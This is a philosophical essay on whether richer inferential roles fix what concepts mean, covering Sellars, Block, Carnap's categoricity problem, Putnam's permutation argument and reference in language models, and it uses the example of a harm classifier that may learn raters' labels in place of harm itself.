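# Does a richer inferential role fix what an AI's concepts mean?

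## What does it mean for a concept's role to fix its meaning?

Inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, is the theory that words and thoughts get their meaning from the inferences they take part in. A word's meaning depends on what leads a speaker to use it and what follows once they have. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the idea to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. For most of its history, philosophers argued about it with human speakers in mind.

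The theory matters for artificial intelligence because developers want models to act on concepts such as harm and honesty but cannot write those concepts in directly. They train models on examples, tasks and instructions. If a concept's role fixes its meaning, enough training of the right kind might settle what a model's concept of harm means, and might even make it match what people mean by the word. If meaning has some other source, developers could train the model to make more inferences without settling what the concept means.

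### Concepts, content and reference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy combines concepts of Dave, Cathy and being taller, and can use each of them again in other thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Cognitive scientists usually treat concepts as mental representations, a little like words in an inner language. Some philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, so having the concept CAT (capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the word or the animal) might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express. The choice matters little for an AI model. Its concepts, if it has any, are internal states that it can use repeatedly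 to sort cases and to reason.

A concept's content is its meaning, or what the concept is about. Reference is the relation between a concept and the things in the world that it picks out. Many philosophers resist the idea that reference is all there is to content, and an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* shows why. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet a cook who knows both phrases but has never connected them can rationally believe that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. The cook reasons differently with each phrase, and an inferential role theorist holds that the difference in meaning lies in this difference in reasoning.

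In the simplest cases, a concept's role looks almost like a definition. To grasp "brother" is, roughly, to be ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". "And" is an even clearer case. A mental symbol stands for "and" if accepting both P and Q leads a thinker to accept the compound, and accepting the compound leads the thinker to accept P and to accept Q. This description doesn't mention any object in the world that "and" refers to.

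### Sellars's three kinds of move

For most words, unlike "and", an account of meaning has to include some connection to the world. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, compares speaking to chess. Putting a pawn on a square is a move because of the pawn's function in the game, and an utterance means something because of its function in a language. Sellars holds that three types of behaviour are essential to any language.

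A *language entry transition* goes from the world into language, as when a speaker sees a red table and says "This table is red". An *intra-linguistic move* goes from one sentence to another, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder". A *language departure transition* goes from language into action, as when a speaker thinks "I will now raise my hand" and then raises it.

Sellars adds that the combinations a speaker avoids matter more than the ones they produce. On this account, the rules of a language are constraints rather than incentives. If Tom is prepared to think, in all seriousness, "It is raining and it is not raining", it would be absurd to report that he *said* "It is not raining" when he only made the noises.

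On Sellars's account, a child comes to follow such rules because parents, who already understand them, reinforce some patterns of speech and extinguish others until the child conforms. If "This is red" ought to be the child's response to red things, then the parents ought to do whatever is likely to bring that about. Developers who reward a model for some answers and penalise it for others play roughly the same role as the parents. The likeness is limited, because Sellars's child, who at first conforms to the rules without grasping them, later learns to talk about language and can then criticise other speakers and itself. Both parents and developers can reinforce only what they notice, so their oversights go into the training too.

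The moves between sentences are usually said to matter because a child could say "red" in front of red things, and not otherwise, without having the concept RED. A thermostat also responds differently to different conditions, and nobody credits it with concepts. To have the concept RED, a thinker must also know that what is red is coloured, and that what is red all over is not blue. Scientific terms are another example. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, observes that students of Newton's mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because the terms have no definitions in words the students already know.

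### Roles inside the head and roles that reach the world

A concept's inferential role is the part of its causal role that has to do with reasoning, deciding and the like. A cheerful thought might improve someone's health, but that effect isn't part of the thought's meaning. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares inferential role to a herring's culinary role, which includes only those of its causes and effects that bear on human dining. Block also shows how one might describe an inferential role without relying on meaning. Suppose a system's internal code contains "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" provided that the system tends to write "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL" when "FELIX IS A CAT" also appears, tends to write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT" when "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL" appears, and so on. An engineer could check for all of this without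 knowing what any of the symbols meant.

Theorists disagree about how much to include. In the strictest *narrow* version only links between thoughts count, which leaves Sellars's entries and departures out. Block's narrow roles are a little more generous. They run from the sense organs to the muscles and stop at the skin, and Block calls them "short-arm" roles. In a *wide* version, with "long-arm" roles, the things a thinker perceives and acts on are themselves part of the role. (The names are a poor guide here. Some authors keep "inferential role semantics" for the narrow version and "conceptual role semantics" for the wide one, while others treat the two as synonyms.)

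In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, Sally lives on Earth and Twin Sally lives on Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ, a different compound from H2O. Neither of them could tell the two liquids apart, and they make exactly the same inferences with the word "water". Yet Sally's word refers to H2O and Twin Sally's refers to XYZ, so a narrow role, however detailed, does not seem to determine reference.

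Block responds with a *two-factor* theory, in which meaning has an internal component, the narrow role, which Sally and her twin share, and an external component, which links their words to different liquids. Block leaves the external component open, though a causal theory of reference might supply it. Gilbert Harman defends a *one-factor* theory in a 1987 paper included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. For Harman, a concept's role already includes relations to things in the world, including past and future ones, so there is no need to split off a narrow part. Even colour concepts, which depend heavily on perception, get some of their content from inference, since greenness is a sign that certain fruits are unripe.

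Robert Brandom, another leading defender of inferential roles, takes a concept's role to consist of the inferences that a speaker *ought* to make, or may make, whereas Block and Harman look to the inferences that a thinker in fact makes or would make. The difference matters when a thinker has a habit of making a mistaken inference, since the thinker does make that inference but shouldn't.

Some of the disagreement between one-factor and two-factor theories is about how to classify the same facts. Suppose a developer connects a model to cameras and lets it learn from the images. Harman would say this enriches the role of the model's concepts, while Block would count much of it as a change to the external factor. They could agree about everything that happened to the model and still disagree about whether role had fixed its meanings. Other disputes are more substantive. One is whether a language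 model's words refer to anything at all. Another is whether every inference counts towards meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if every inference does count, no two minds might ever share a concept.

### The rival view: meaning as a causal link

Fodor's own account of meaning is instead a causal theory. According to causal theories, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the idea with an example that goes back to Dennis Stampe's 1977 work, in which a photograph shows Judy, and not her identical twin Trudy, because Judy stood in front of the camera. The photograph resembles both twins, so resemblance cannot explain why it shows Judy. Fred Dretske developed a version based on information, roughly in the way that a tree's rings carry information about its age. Fodor takes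 meaning to be purely a matter of reference and, according to Block's *Holism* (1998), accepts that there could be a mind with only one belief. An inferential role theorist would find that hard to make sense of, because a lone belief has no other beliefs to support or follow from.

Causal theories face what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Foxes seen from far off in bad light also cause people to think DOG. A causal theory must explain why the concept means *dog*, so that these people are mistaken, and not *dog or fox*, so that they are right. It must also explain why the concept doesn't mean the image of the dog on the retina, which causes the thought just as reliably as the dog does. Counting only causes under normal conditions doesn't solve this second problem, since the retinal image is there even in the best light. Other causal theorists appeal to what natural selection designed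 the concept for, or to the way some causal laws depend on others. No solution has won general agreement.

An inferential role theorist could reply that our inferences pick out the dog, because people infer that a dog has a heart and may bite the postman, but infer nothing of the kind about retinal images. This reply fails if someone could reinterpret "heart", "bite" and "postman" along with "dog" so that all the inferences still came out true.

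### HARM, or WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL?

A similar puzzle arises for AI. Suppose a company wants a model to flag harmful requests. It pays raters to read requests and mark the harmful ones, then trains a model to reproduce their marks. After training, some internal state of the model becomes active for just the sort of request that raters mark, and whenever it is active, the model raises a flag. That state might be the concept HARM, but it might also be the concept WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL.

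The concepts HARM and WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL agree on nearly all the training data. Both apply to a request for help with poisoning a neighbour's dog, and neither applies to a request for a bread recipe. They differ on a dangerous request in technical jargon that the raters did not understand, or a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer program that a tired rater marked as harmful by mistake. In those cases the label follows the rater. So the data, taken at face value, fit WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL slightly better than HARM, which fits only if we treat some of the labels as errors.

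The raters' judgement comes between harm and the model's concept, much as the retinal image comes between the dog and the thought. But a retinal image is present every time someone sees a dog, whereas the raters' judgement shaped the concept during training and need not play any part in its later use.

The concepts "harmful" and "would be marked by raters" have different inferential roles. If a request is harmful, it would still be harmful if no rater ever saw it, and rewording it to get past the raters would not make it safe. Neither conclusion follows from the fact that raters would mark it. But a model that only flags requests has no occasion to draw or reject these conclusions, so its concept has a very thin role that doesn't clearly favour either reading. A richer role is appealing because it might favour one.

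"Richer" can mean several things for an AI, and these may have different effects. Developers can add *inferences* by training the model on arguments that connect harm with injury, consent, intention and excuses. They can add *tasks*, so that the state that now raises flags must also be used to give safety advice or predict which accidents a product will cause. They can also add *contact with the world* through images, the results of the model's own actions, and corrections from people whom a bad answer hurt. In Sellars's terms, new inferences add moves from sentence to sentence, new contact adds entries and departures, and a new task adds whichever moves it requires.

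"Fixing" a meaning is just as ambiguous. It can mean that only one interpretation fits everything about the concept's role. In the standard example of failure, a person has so far said "blue" of all and only blue things, which fits both *blue* and *blue until 2146AD and green thereafter*. "Fixing" can also mean that the model's concept matches the human one, or that the model applies the concept correctly in new cases, for example by flagging the requests that really are harmful.

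Whether a concept has a definite meaning, whether that meaning is the human one, and whether a model applies the concept correctly are separate questions. Richer training might leave only one possible interpretation, and that interpretation might be WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL. The meaning would be definite, but it would not be the human one. A model might share the human concept and still misapply it, as people who know what a dog is sometimes mistake a coyote for one. And a model with the raters' concept might flag the right requests for years, as long as the raters would have judged those requests correctly and nobody had learned how to fool them.

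## Can adding inferences rule out every rival interpretation?

Nobody could list every inference that belongs to the concept of harm, so it is hard to tell whether all of them together would leave only one interpretation. The question is easier to answer for logic, because textbooks give the rules for "and", "or" and "not" in full, and mathematicians can prove which interpretations respect those rules. If inferences alone can fix a meaning, they should fix the meanings of these three words.

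Carnap at first assumed that rules of inference fix the meanings of the logical symbols. Horvat and Toader (2023), in *Carnap on Quantum Mechanics*, quote his 1937 remark that any choice of rules "will determine what meaning is to be assigned to the fundamental logical symbols". In *Formalization of Logic* (1943), he proved that the standard rules of classical logic do not fix those meanings.

### "And" passes, "or" and "not" fail

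A *valuation* labels every sentence of a language true or false. It respects an argument unless it labels all the premises true and the conclusion false. We can find out how much a set of rules settles about a word by collecting every valuation that respects all the arguments the rules allow and checking whether those valuations treat the word alike.

The valuations that obey the inference rules do all give "and" its usual truth table. A valuation that labelled p and q both true but "p and q" false would break the rule for inferring the whole from its parts. One that labelled "p and q" true but either part false would break a rule for inferring that part from the whole.

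Inference rules fix the meanings of "or" and "not" less well, because two odd valuations obey every rule. The *all-true* valuation labels every sentence true. It breaks no rule, because breaking one requires a false conclusion. The *theorems-only* valuation labels a sentence true if logic can prove it from no premises, and false otherwise. It breaks no rule either, because whatever follows from theorems is itself a theorem. Logic can prove "It is raining or it is not raining" but cannot prove either half, so this valuation labels the whole sentence true and both halves false.

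| Valuation | p | not-p | p or not-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, when it is raining | true | false | true |
| Ordinary, when it is dry | false | true | true |
| All-true | true | true | true |
| Theorems-only | false | false | true |

In the bottom row, a disjunction is true although both of its parts are false. The same valuation makes "p or p" false, and that is also a disjunction of two false sentences, so "or" has no truth table under this valuation.

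Adding inferences can't rule out the rival interpretations because there are none left to add. Classical logic is complete, which means that its rules already allow every argument from premises to a single conclusion that the ordinary truth tables make valid. *Carnap’s (Categoricity) Problem* (2025), a survey of proposed solutions, stresses that a system can capture exactly what follows from what and still allow more than one interpretation of its words. The range of rivals is limited, though. Carnap showed that every nonstandard valuation, except the one that makes all sentences true, makes some sentence and its negation both false, and if anything forces the standard truth table on "or", "not" or "if", the others must have their standard tables too.

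### Remedies, and what an inferentialist might say about them

Carnap's own remedy was to allow arguments with several conclusions. Such an argument is good if at least one of its conclusions is true whenever all its premises are. We can then conclude the pair "p, not-p" from no premises, which excludes the theorems-only valuation because it makes both false. We can also go from p and not-p to an empty list of conclusions. This means that p and not-p can't both be true, so the all-true valuation is excluded too.

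This works, but it isn't obvious that an inferentialist can use it. Inferentialism was attractive because meaning would come from what people actually do, and people don't argue from premises to a list of conclusions. The device is also circular, because to understand the list, a reader has to take it as "at least one of these is true", which is already the meaning of "or". Alonzo Church made a similar complaint in his review of Carnap's book, calling the device "a concealed use of semantics".

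People also reject sentences, so another remedy gives rejection its own rules. Under one rule, anyone who rejects both p and not-p must reject "p or not-p". On the theorems-only valuation, the first two rejections are correct but the third is a mistake, so the rule excludes that valuation. Under another rule, anyone who accepts p must reject not-p. This excludes the all-true valuation, on which not-p is true and rejecting it is a mistake.

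Critics reply that rejection looks a lot like "not" under another name. They add that one could reinterpret the whole practice so that every acceptance and rejection counts as correct, and then the same problem arises for acceptance and rejection themselves. Defenders answer that speakers already accept and reject sentences, and that the question was only whether this practice fixes what "not" means. That seems fair, but this answer relies on rejection, a second thing speakers do with sentences, rather than on more inferences from accepted sentences to accepted sentences.

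James Garson showed that the old rules can exclude more interpretations under a stricter test. One such rule is proof by cases: if "p or q" holds, and r follows from p and also from q, then r holds. Carnap's test requires a valuation to respect only the finished arguments that such rules let us prove. Garson's test applies to the rule itself, so a valuation that respects everything that goes into the rule must also respect what comes out. The theorems-only valuation fails this test when q is not-p and r is p. It labels "p or not-p" true and respects the step from p to p. It also respects the step from not-p to p, but only because it labels not-p false. It should therefore label p true, but it doesn't.

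Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, defend this test on the ground that people actually accept one inference on condition that they accept certain others. Garson eventually abandoned the test, partly because the usual rules for "every" seemed to fail it, and Murzi and Topey rewrite those rules so that they pass. However, the outcome then depends on how one writes the rules, since two systems can prove the same arguments while only one of them fixes the meanings. The test would therefore not help fix meanings for a learner who had picked up which arguments are good without following any particular rules.

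Denis Bonnay and Dag Westerståhl restrict the interpretations rather than change the rules, an approach that *Carnap’s Problem, Definability and Compositionality* (2024) also examines. They require that at least one sentence be false, which excludes the all-true valuation. They also require compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. If meanings here are just truth values, this excludes the theorems-only valuation. Both p and not-p are false on that valuation, so "p or not-p" should have the same value as "p or p". But "p or not-p" is true because it is a theorem, and "p or p" is false because it isn't.

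Both requirements are very plausible, but Murzi and Topey object that an inferentialist has to justify them by the way people reason, and it isn't clear how. Compositionality also rules out fewer interpretations once there are more than two truth values. The 2025 survey describes a three-valued logic in which an unintended valuation is compositional and consistent with all the valid arguments.

"Everything" raises a version of the same problem. A speaker who follows all the usual rules might still use "everything" to cover only some of the objects there are. Vann McGee suggests that speakers hold the rules in an *open-ended* way, meaning that they would keep following them however their language grew. Suppose the speaker adds a name for one of the omitted objects, and a predicate true of exactly the objects that "everything" covers. "Everything has this property" is now true and "The newly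 named object has it" is false, although the speaker is committed to inferring the second from the first. Murzi and Topey think that McGee's full argument needs a false premise about how languages can grow, but they keep the open-endedness. On their account, it guarantees that the range of "everything" stays the same however one shuffles the objects. A range that omitted an object would change, since some shuffle would bring that object in.

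### Numbers that no list of truths excludes

Arithmetic has many truths we can add to its usual axioms, but adding them doesn't rule out every rival interpretation. We can start with the first-order Peano axioms for the whole numbers, where "every" and "some" range over numbers but not over sets of numbers. We can then add every true first-order sentence of arithmetic, including the ones nobody will ever prove. Finally, we can add a new name, d, with an endless list of sentences: d is not 0, d is not 1, d is not 2, and so on.

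This collection contains no contradiction. A proof of one would have finitely many steps, so it would use only finitely many sentences from the list, and those can all be made true by letting d name an ordinary number larger than any named in them. It is a basic theorem of logic that every first-order theory without a contradiction has a *model*, a structure in which all its sentences are true. In this collection's model, d is a number with a successor and a predecessor, but it can't be reached by counting up from 0. Logicians call such models non-standard. Exactly the same sentences of arithmetic are true in them as are true of the ordinary numbers.

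The *omega-rule* is a different sort of rule, with infinitely many premises. If 0 has a property, and 1 has it, and so on through all the numerals, the rule lets us infer that every number has it. Every true first-order sentence of arithmetic follows from the Peano axioms once this rule is added, but Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) point out in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_{ω1,ω}* that the resulting theory still has non-standard models. In its classical form, the rule applies only to properties that the original vocabulary can express, and that vocabulary has no name for d.

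Baldwin and Brîncuş change the rule so that the property may mention d. If there were a stray number, we could call it d and consider the property of not being d. Every ordinary number has this property, because d is not an ordinary number. By the modified rule, everything then has it, including d. So d is not d, which is a contradiction, and no structure with a stray number can satisfy the rule. Every remaining model has the same structure as the ordinary numbers, and logicians call such a theory *categorical*. The argument works even for Robinson arithmetic, which is much weaker than Peano arithmetic and has no principle of induction.

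The rule can leave open which things an ordinary concept applies to. Baldwin and Brîncuş give the example of a language with infinitely many names and two predicates, F and G, and a theory that requires only that the names stand for different things. Their rule ensures that there are no objects beyond the named ones, but it doesn't determine which are F and which are G, so uncountably many different models remain. Similarly, someone could know exactly which requests exist without knowing which are harmful.

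The proof may presuppose what it is meant to establish. Tim Button and Sean Walsh argue that this happens whenever someone uses a logic stronger than first-order logic to explain how we can mean the ordinary numbers, because describing the stronger logic requires the concepts at issue. The phrase "and so on through all the numerals" certainly seems to rely on the number sequence.

Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics*, reply that their rule needs only the notions of finite and countably infinite sets, and that one can define both without numbers. On the definition they take from Georg Cantor and Richard Dedekind, a set is finite if one can't pair all its members one-to-one with only some of them. The rule's premises don't have to come in any order, so the rule doesn't mention a sequence. They acknowledge assuming that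 the language starts with countably many names and that one can always name a further object.

This answers the charge as far as order and induction go. A sceptic can still object that non-standard models can be countable too. If the original stock of names already covered the strays in such a model, the rule would hold there as well. The proof works because the names on the list stand only for 0, 1, 2 and the rest of the ordinary numbers, which is close to what we wanted explained. Also, no one can check infinitely many premises. Baldwin and Brîncuş agree with Church that speakers cannot systematically follow a rule of this kind in practice, and give it a place in the theory of formal languages. The rule is a good account of which constraint would exclude the strays, but it does much less to explain how a finite thinker, or a finite network, comes to be under that constraint.

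### Swapping what the words refer to

Even a categorical theory settles only the structure of its subject, meaning how the objects relate to one another, and not which objects they are. An argument based on this goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, and Putnam later turned it into a general challenge to the idea that our words have definite reference.

A world of three objects is enough to show this. The objects are requests to an AI model: one for help with poisoning a dog, one for a bread recipe, and one for a poem. Their names are "Poison", "Bread" and "Poem". Only the poison request is harmful. It is riskier than the other two, and the bread request is slightly riskier than the poem request because baking involves a hot oven.

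We can reassign the names so that "Poison" refers to the bread request, "Bread" to the poem request, and "Poem" to the poison request, and then adjust the predicates to match.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Poison" | the poison request | the bread request |
| "Bread" | the bread request | the poem request |
| "Poem" | the poem request | the poison request |
| "is harmful" | true of the poison request | true of the bread request |
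| "is riskier than" | holds of poison over bread, poison over poem, bread over poem | holds of bread over poem, bread over poison, poem over poison |

"Poison is harmful" is true on both readings. It is true on the shifted reading because "Poison" refers to the bread request and "is harmful" is true of that request. "Bread is harmful" is false on both readings, and "Whatever is harmful is riskier than everything else" is true on both. No sentence in this language changes its truth value between the two readings.

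Every sentence has the same truth value on the shifted reading as on the ordinary one. If π(x) is the object that takes the place of x in the shuffle, then a name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate is true of π(x) exactly when it was true of x. So "n is F" has the same truth value on both readings, and relations behave in the same way. "And", "or" and "not" only combine truth values that haven't changed. "Every" and "some" aren't affected because the shuffle neither adds nor removes objects.

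This makes the shifted reading harder to rule out than WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL. That concept differs from HARM on certain requests, such as the dangerous one in jargon that no rater understood, so a sentence about one of those requests could distinguish the two. But the shifted reading makes exactly the same sentences true as the ordinary reading does. Even if a developer trained a model on every truth about these three requests and every valid argument connecting those truths, "harmful" could still apply to the bread recipe.

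Chalmers explains the problem in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. Suppose every nonlogical word refers by description to whatever plays a certain role in the speaker's overall theory. The words in those descriptions also get their reference this way, so we can replace them all and state the theory in purely logical vocabulary. The theory then amounts to little more than the claim that some things, properties and relations exist and are arranged in a certain pattern. Any world with the right number of objects will satisfy it, usually in many ways.

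A natural answer is that "harmful" refers to harmful requests because people's encounters with harm cause them to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "Causation fixes reference" to everything else the speaker accepts, we can reinterpret "causation" and "reference" along with the rest. Murzi and Topey agree with many philosophers that this reply misses the point, because causation itself is supposed to fix reference, not anyone's acceptance of a sentence about causation. Chalmers draws the same distinction between constraints internal to a theory, which work because the speaker accepts them, and external constraints, which don't depend on the speaker accepting anything.

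So Putnam's argument shows that telling a speaker more can't fix what the speaker's words refer to, but it doesn't show that reference is hopelessly indefinite. Training a model to write "By 'harmful' I mean harmful" only adds another sentence that is also true on the shifted reading.

### Are some properties easier to refer to?

David Lewis accepted that something outside the speaker's theory must help rule out rival interpretations. He proposed that the world itself helps, because some properties are more *natural* than others. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass, and other properties are less natural the harder they are to define in terms of the fundamental ones. On the resulting view, as Mokriski (2020) summarizes it in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, a predicate refers to the property with the best balance of naturalness and fit with how people use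 the word. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted words.

Naturalness works well against the shifted reading. With three requests, the shifted property looks natural enough, but over millions of requests, the things that are "harmful" in the shifted sense would have nothing in common except their places in the shuffle. Because the two readings fit usage equally well, naturalness settles the choice in favor of the unshifted one.

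Chalmers asks what happens when the more natural interpretation of a word differs from the one that fits its usage. "Gold" refers to the element, which is a more natural category than things that are either the element or fool's gold. But speakers who learn the chemistry also judge that fool's gold isn't gold. Naturalness seems to matter here because speakers intend "gold" to stand for a natural kind, so naturalness is part of their theory. They care less about it with "weight", and even less with "Canberra".

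To show that naturalness independently helps determine what words refer to, one would need a case in which it outweighs what informed speakers say after reflection. Chalmers considers "Europe", which we take to refer to a region with a very complicated outline. A rectangle would be simpler. If naturalness could outweigh our judgment, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends, which is hard to believe.

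Lewis's defenders can retreat to the claim that naturalness only breaks ties. Shuffled readings are perfect ties, so this modest role is the one needed to answer Putnam's argument. Chalmers finds the position odd, though possible. If speakers' own theories already say which of their words stand for natural properties, then naturalness, as an external constraint, has to settle the reference of only the word "natural", and the theories can settle the rest. Chalmers would sooner look for other external constraints, such as conscious acquaintance with certain qualities and inferential role itself, which might fix logical and mathematical concepts without the thinker having any theory about it.

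Tie-breaking is of limited use for the model trained on raters' marks. It rules out the jumble, but HARM and WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL are both very far from physics, and it isn't clear which is closer. Harm depends on injury, interests, consent and much else, and its boundary may be very complicated. What a particular group of people would mark is complicated in a different way. Lewis's measure also ranks properties by their distance from physics, which need not match how easily a neural network learns them. Theorems about when training tasks force a network to recover the factors behind its data would be a better guide to what it learns easily.

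### Holding one name in place

The number of constraints is a poor guide to how much they exclude, because adding more of the same kind may exclude nothing, while a single constraint of a new kind can exclude a great deal. The full set of valid single-conclusion arguments did not rule out the theorems-only valuation, but one rule about rejection did. Similarly, the stray numbers were compatible with every truth of arithmetic and were excluded only by adding a rule that could refer to them by name.

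There are six ways to assign the three names to the three requests, including the ordinary one, and each comes with its own adjusted predicates. No number of further sentences in the same vocabulary would exclude any of the six. Now suppose an *external anchor* ties the name "Poison" to the poison request. An external anchor is a link from a word or concept to the world or to other speakers that isn't itself an inference, such as a causal connection or deference to people who already use the name. This anchor rules out four of the six readings. The remaining two differ on which request is "Bread" and which is "Poem", but on both of them "harmful" is true only of the poison request.

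The anchor does not help to choose between HARM and WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL, since both apply only to the poison request in this small world. Ordinary inferences do help. Suppose the model also accepts the sentence "Some harmful requests would get past the raters." If "harmful" meant what the raters would mark, that sentence would be a contradiction, provided that "raters" and "get past" already have their usual meanings.

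## What connects a network of inferences to things in the world?

In the small world of three requests, a single tie between the name "Poison" and the poison request was enough to stop "harmful" from applying to the bread recipe. A language model that learns only from text seems to have no such ties. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus had to find a coconut, its skill with the word wouldn't help, because it knows which words go with "coconut" but not what any of them refer to.

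Specialists disagree about how much this matters. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Can there be meaning without reference?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus story's assumption that words get their meaning from what they refer to. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" couldn't have one. Even "postage stamp" depends less on its referents than it seems to. Nobody learned the term by considering stamps that were made of clear glass, larger than a house, or made by intelligent ants out of pheromones. Yet we would count all of these as stamps, provided that people paid for them and attached them to letters to get the letters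 delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept's links to payment, letters and delivery largely determine its meaning, and that a model which has learned those links already has part of the concept.

They think text is a good source for such links because human concepts produced it. One can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces those movements, and learning concepts from text might work the same way. To tell whether a given model has succeeded, one then has to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because this can't be determined from its architecture and training data.

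Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. They also suggest that the right relationships between concepts allow a thinker to determine what a concept refers to. This holds for the concept of a stamp only if the thinker's concepts of letters and payment already refer to letters and payments. If they don't, the shuffled readings from the last section apply to the whole group of concepts at once. Reference can hardly be optional for a model that flags harmful requests, since the developer mainly cares which requests its concept of harmfulness picks out.

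Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five standard positions and defends a sixth.

| Position | Do models learn how words relate to one another? | Do they also achieve reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Structural match | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure resembles the world's |
| Chains of use | Yes | Yes, because their words come from people who already refer with them |
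| Chatbots only | Yes | Only if they learn from people's feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through internal structure and outside links together |

Søgaard puts Piantadosi and Hill under "inference only" and suspects that most defenders of "syntax only" belong there too. Models can handle text they have never seen, and they are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training data. It is therefore hard to deny that they draw inferences, and the remaining dispute is whether their words refer to things in the world.

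Some inferentialists would not try to connect the network to things in the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's philosophy to language models and hold that meaning comes from the norms of a linguistic practice rather than from words representing the world. They identify human feedback as a source of these norms. Annotators rank a model's answers, a second model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. They combine this account with a consensus theory of truth.

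This is awkward for the concept HARM, because nothing distinguishes it from WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL if the relevant consensus is the raters'. A follower of Brandom could answer that the practice includes everyone who uses the word, even people who tell the raters they got a case wrong. That seems right, but then the norms come from much more than the feedback the model received.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

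Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases to ask what reference requires. In the first, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants said nothing, but Luke said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

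The difference comes from how Luke learned the name. He picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself, so his word refers to Peano. His beliefs can't explain this, because the one sentence he has read about Peano was wrong. If his word referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel. Deference to experts can also fix what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they are still wrong if they point at an elm and say "beech", because their word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

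Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the octopus problem. A model's training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, not just shapes. That history of use may be enough to make the model's words refer, whether or not the model has access to the history, though Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. On their account, whether a language model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't.

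Some philosophers think conversation can connect a system's inferences to the world. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that plain language models can't understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. In his view, chatbots might share our concepts, since they depend on what people tell them and can defer to them. If a chatbot learns that experts don't count something as an elm, it should stop representing it as one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal vectors can have meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Søgaard groups them with Butlin as philosophers who think human feedback could provide the connection.

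Søgaard thinks this view leads to absurdity. He imagines a language model so good at dialogue that further training on conversations leaves every parameter unchanged. The view implies that the resulting chatbot refers to things and the original model doesn't, although they are identical. If people then shared copies of both online, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, depending on which model they were copied from.

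Externalists, who hold that factors outside the head help to fix reference, already accept something like this. Although Sally and her twin are alike on the inside, their word "water" refers to different liquids. But a difference in content between two identical copies can't explain any difference in what they do, so it does little to help a developer predict a model's behaviour.

Søgaard's other objection is more damaging to the claim that chains of use alone connect words to things in the world. Suppose two models see the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other from "Benny". Both are at the end of the same chain of use, though the first has plainly learned more about doors. Even a model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would be at the end of that chain.

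### Does reference need an intention?

A chain of use may not be enough to fix what a name refers to, even for people. Saul Kripke, who developed the causal account of names, pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. To preserve the reference, the new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from.

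Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that every use of a word needs an intention to select among its possible meanings. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment depends on which she meant. They claim that language models have no intentions of the right kind, so the models' outputs mean nothing. In their view, readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

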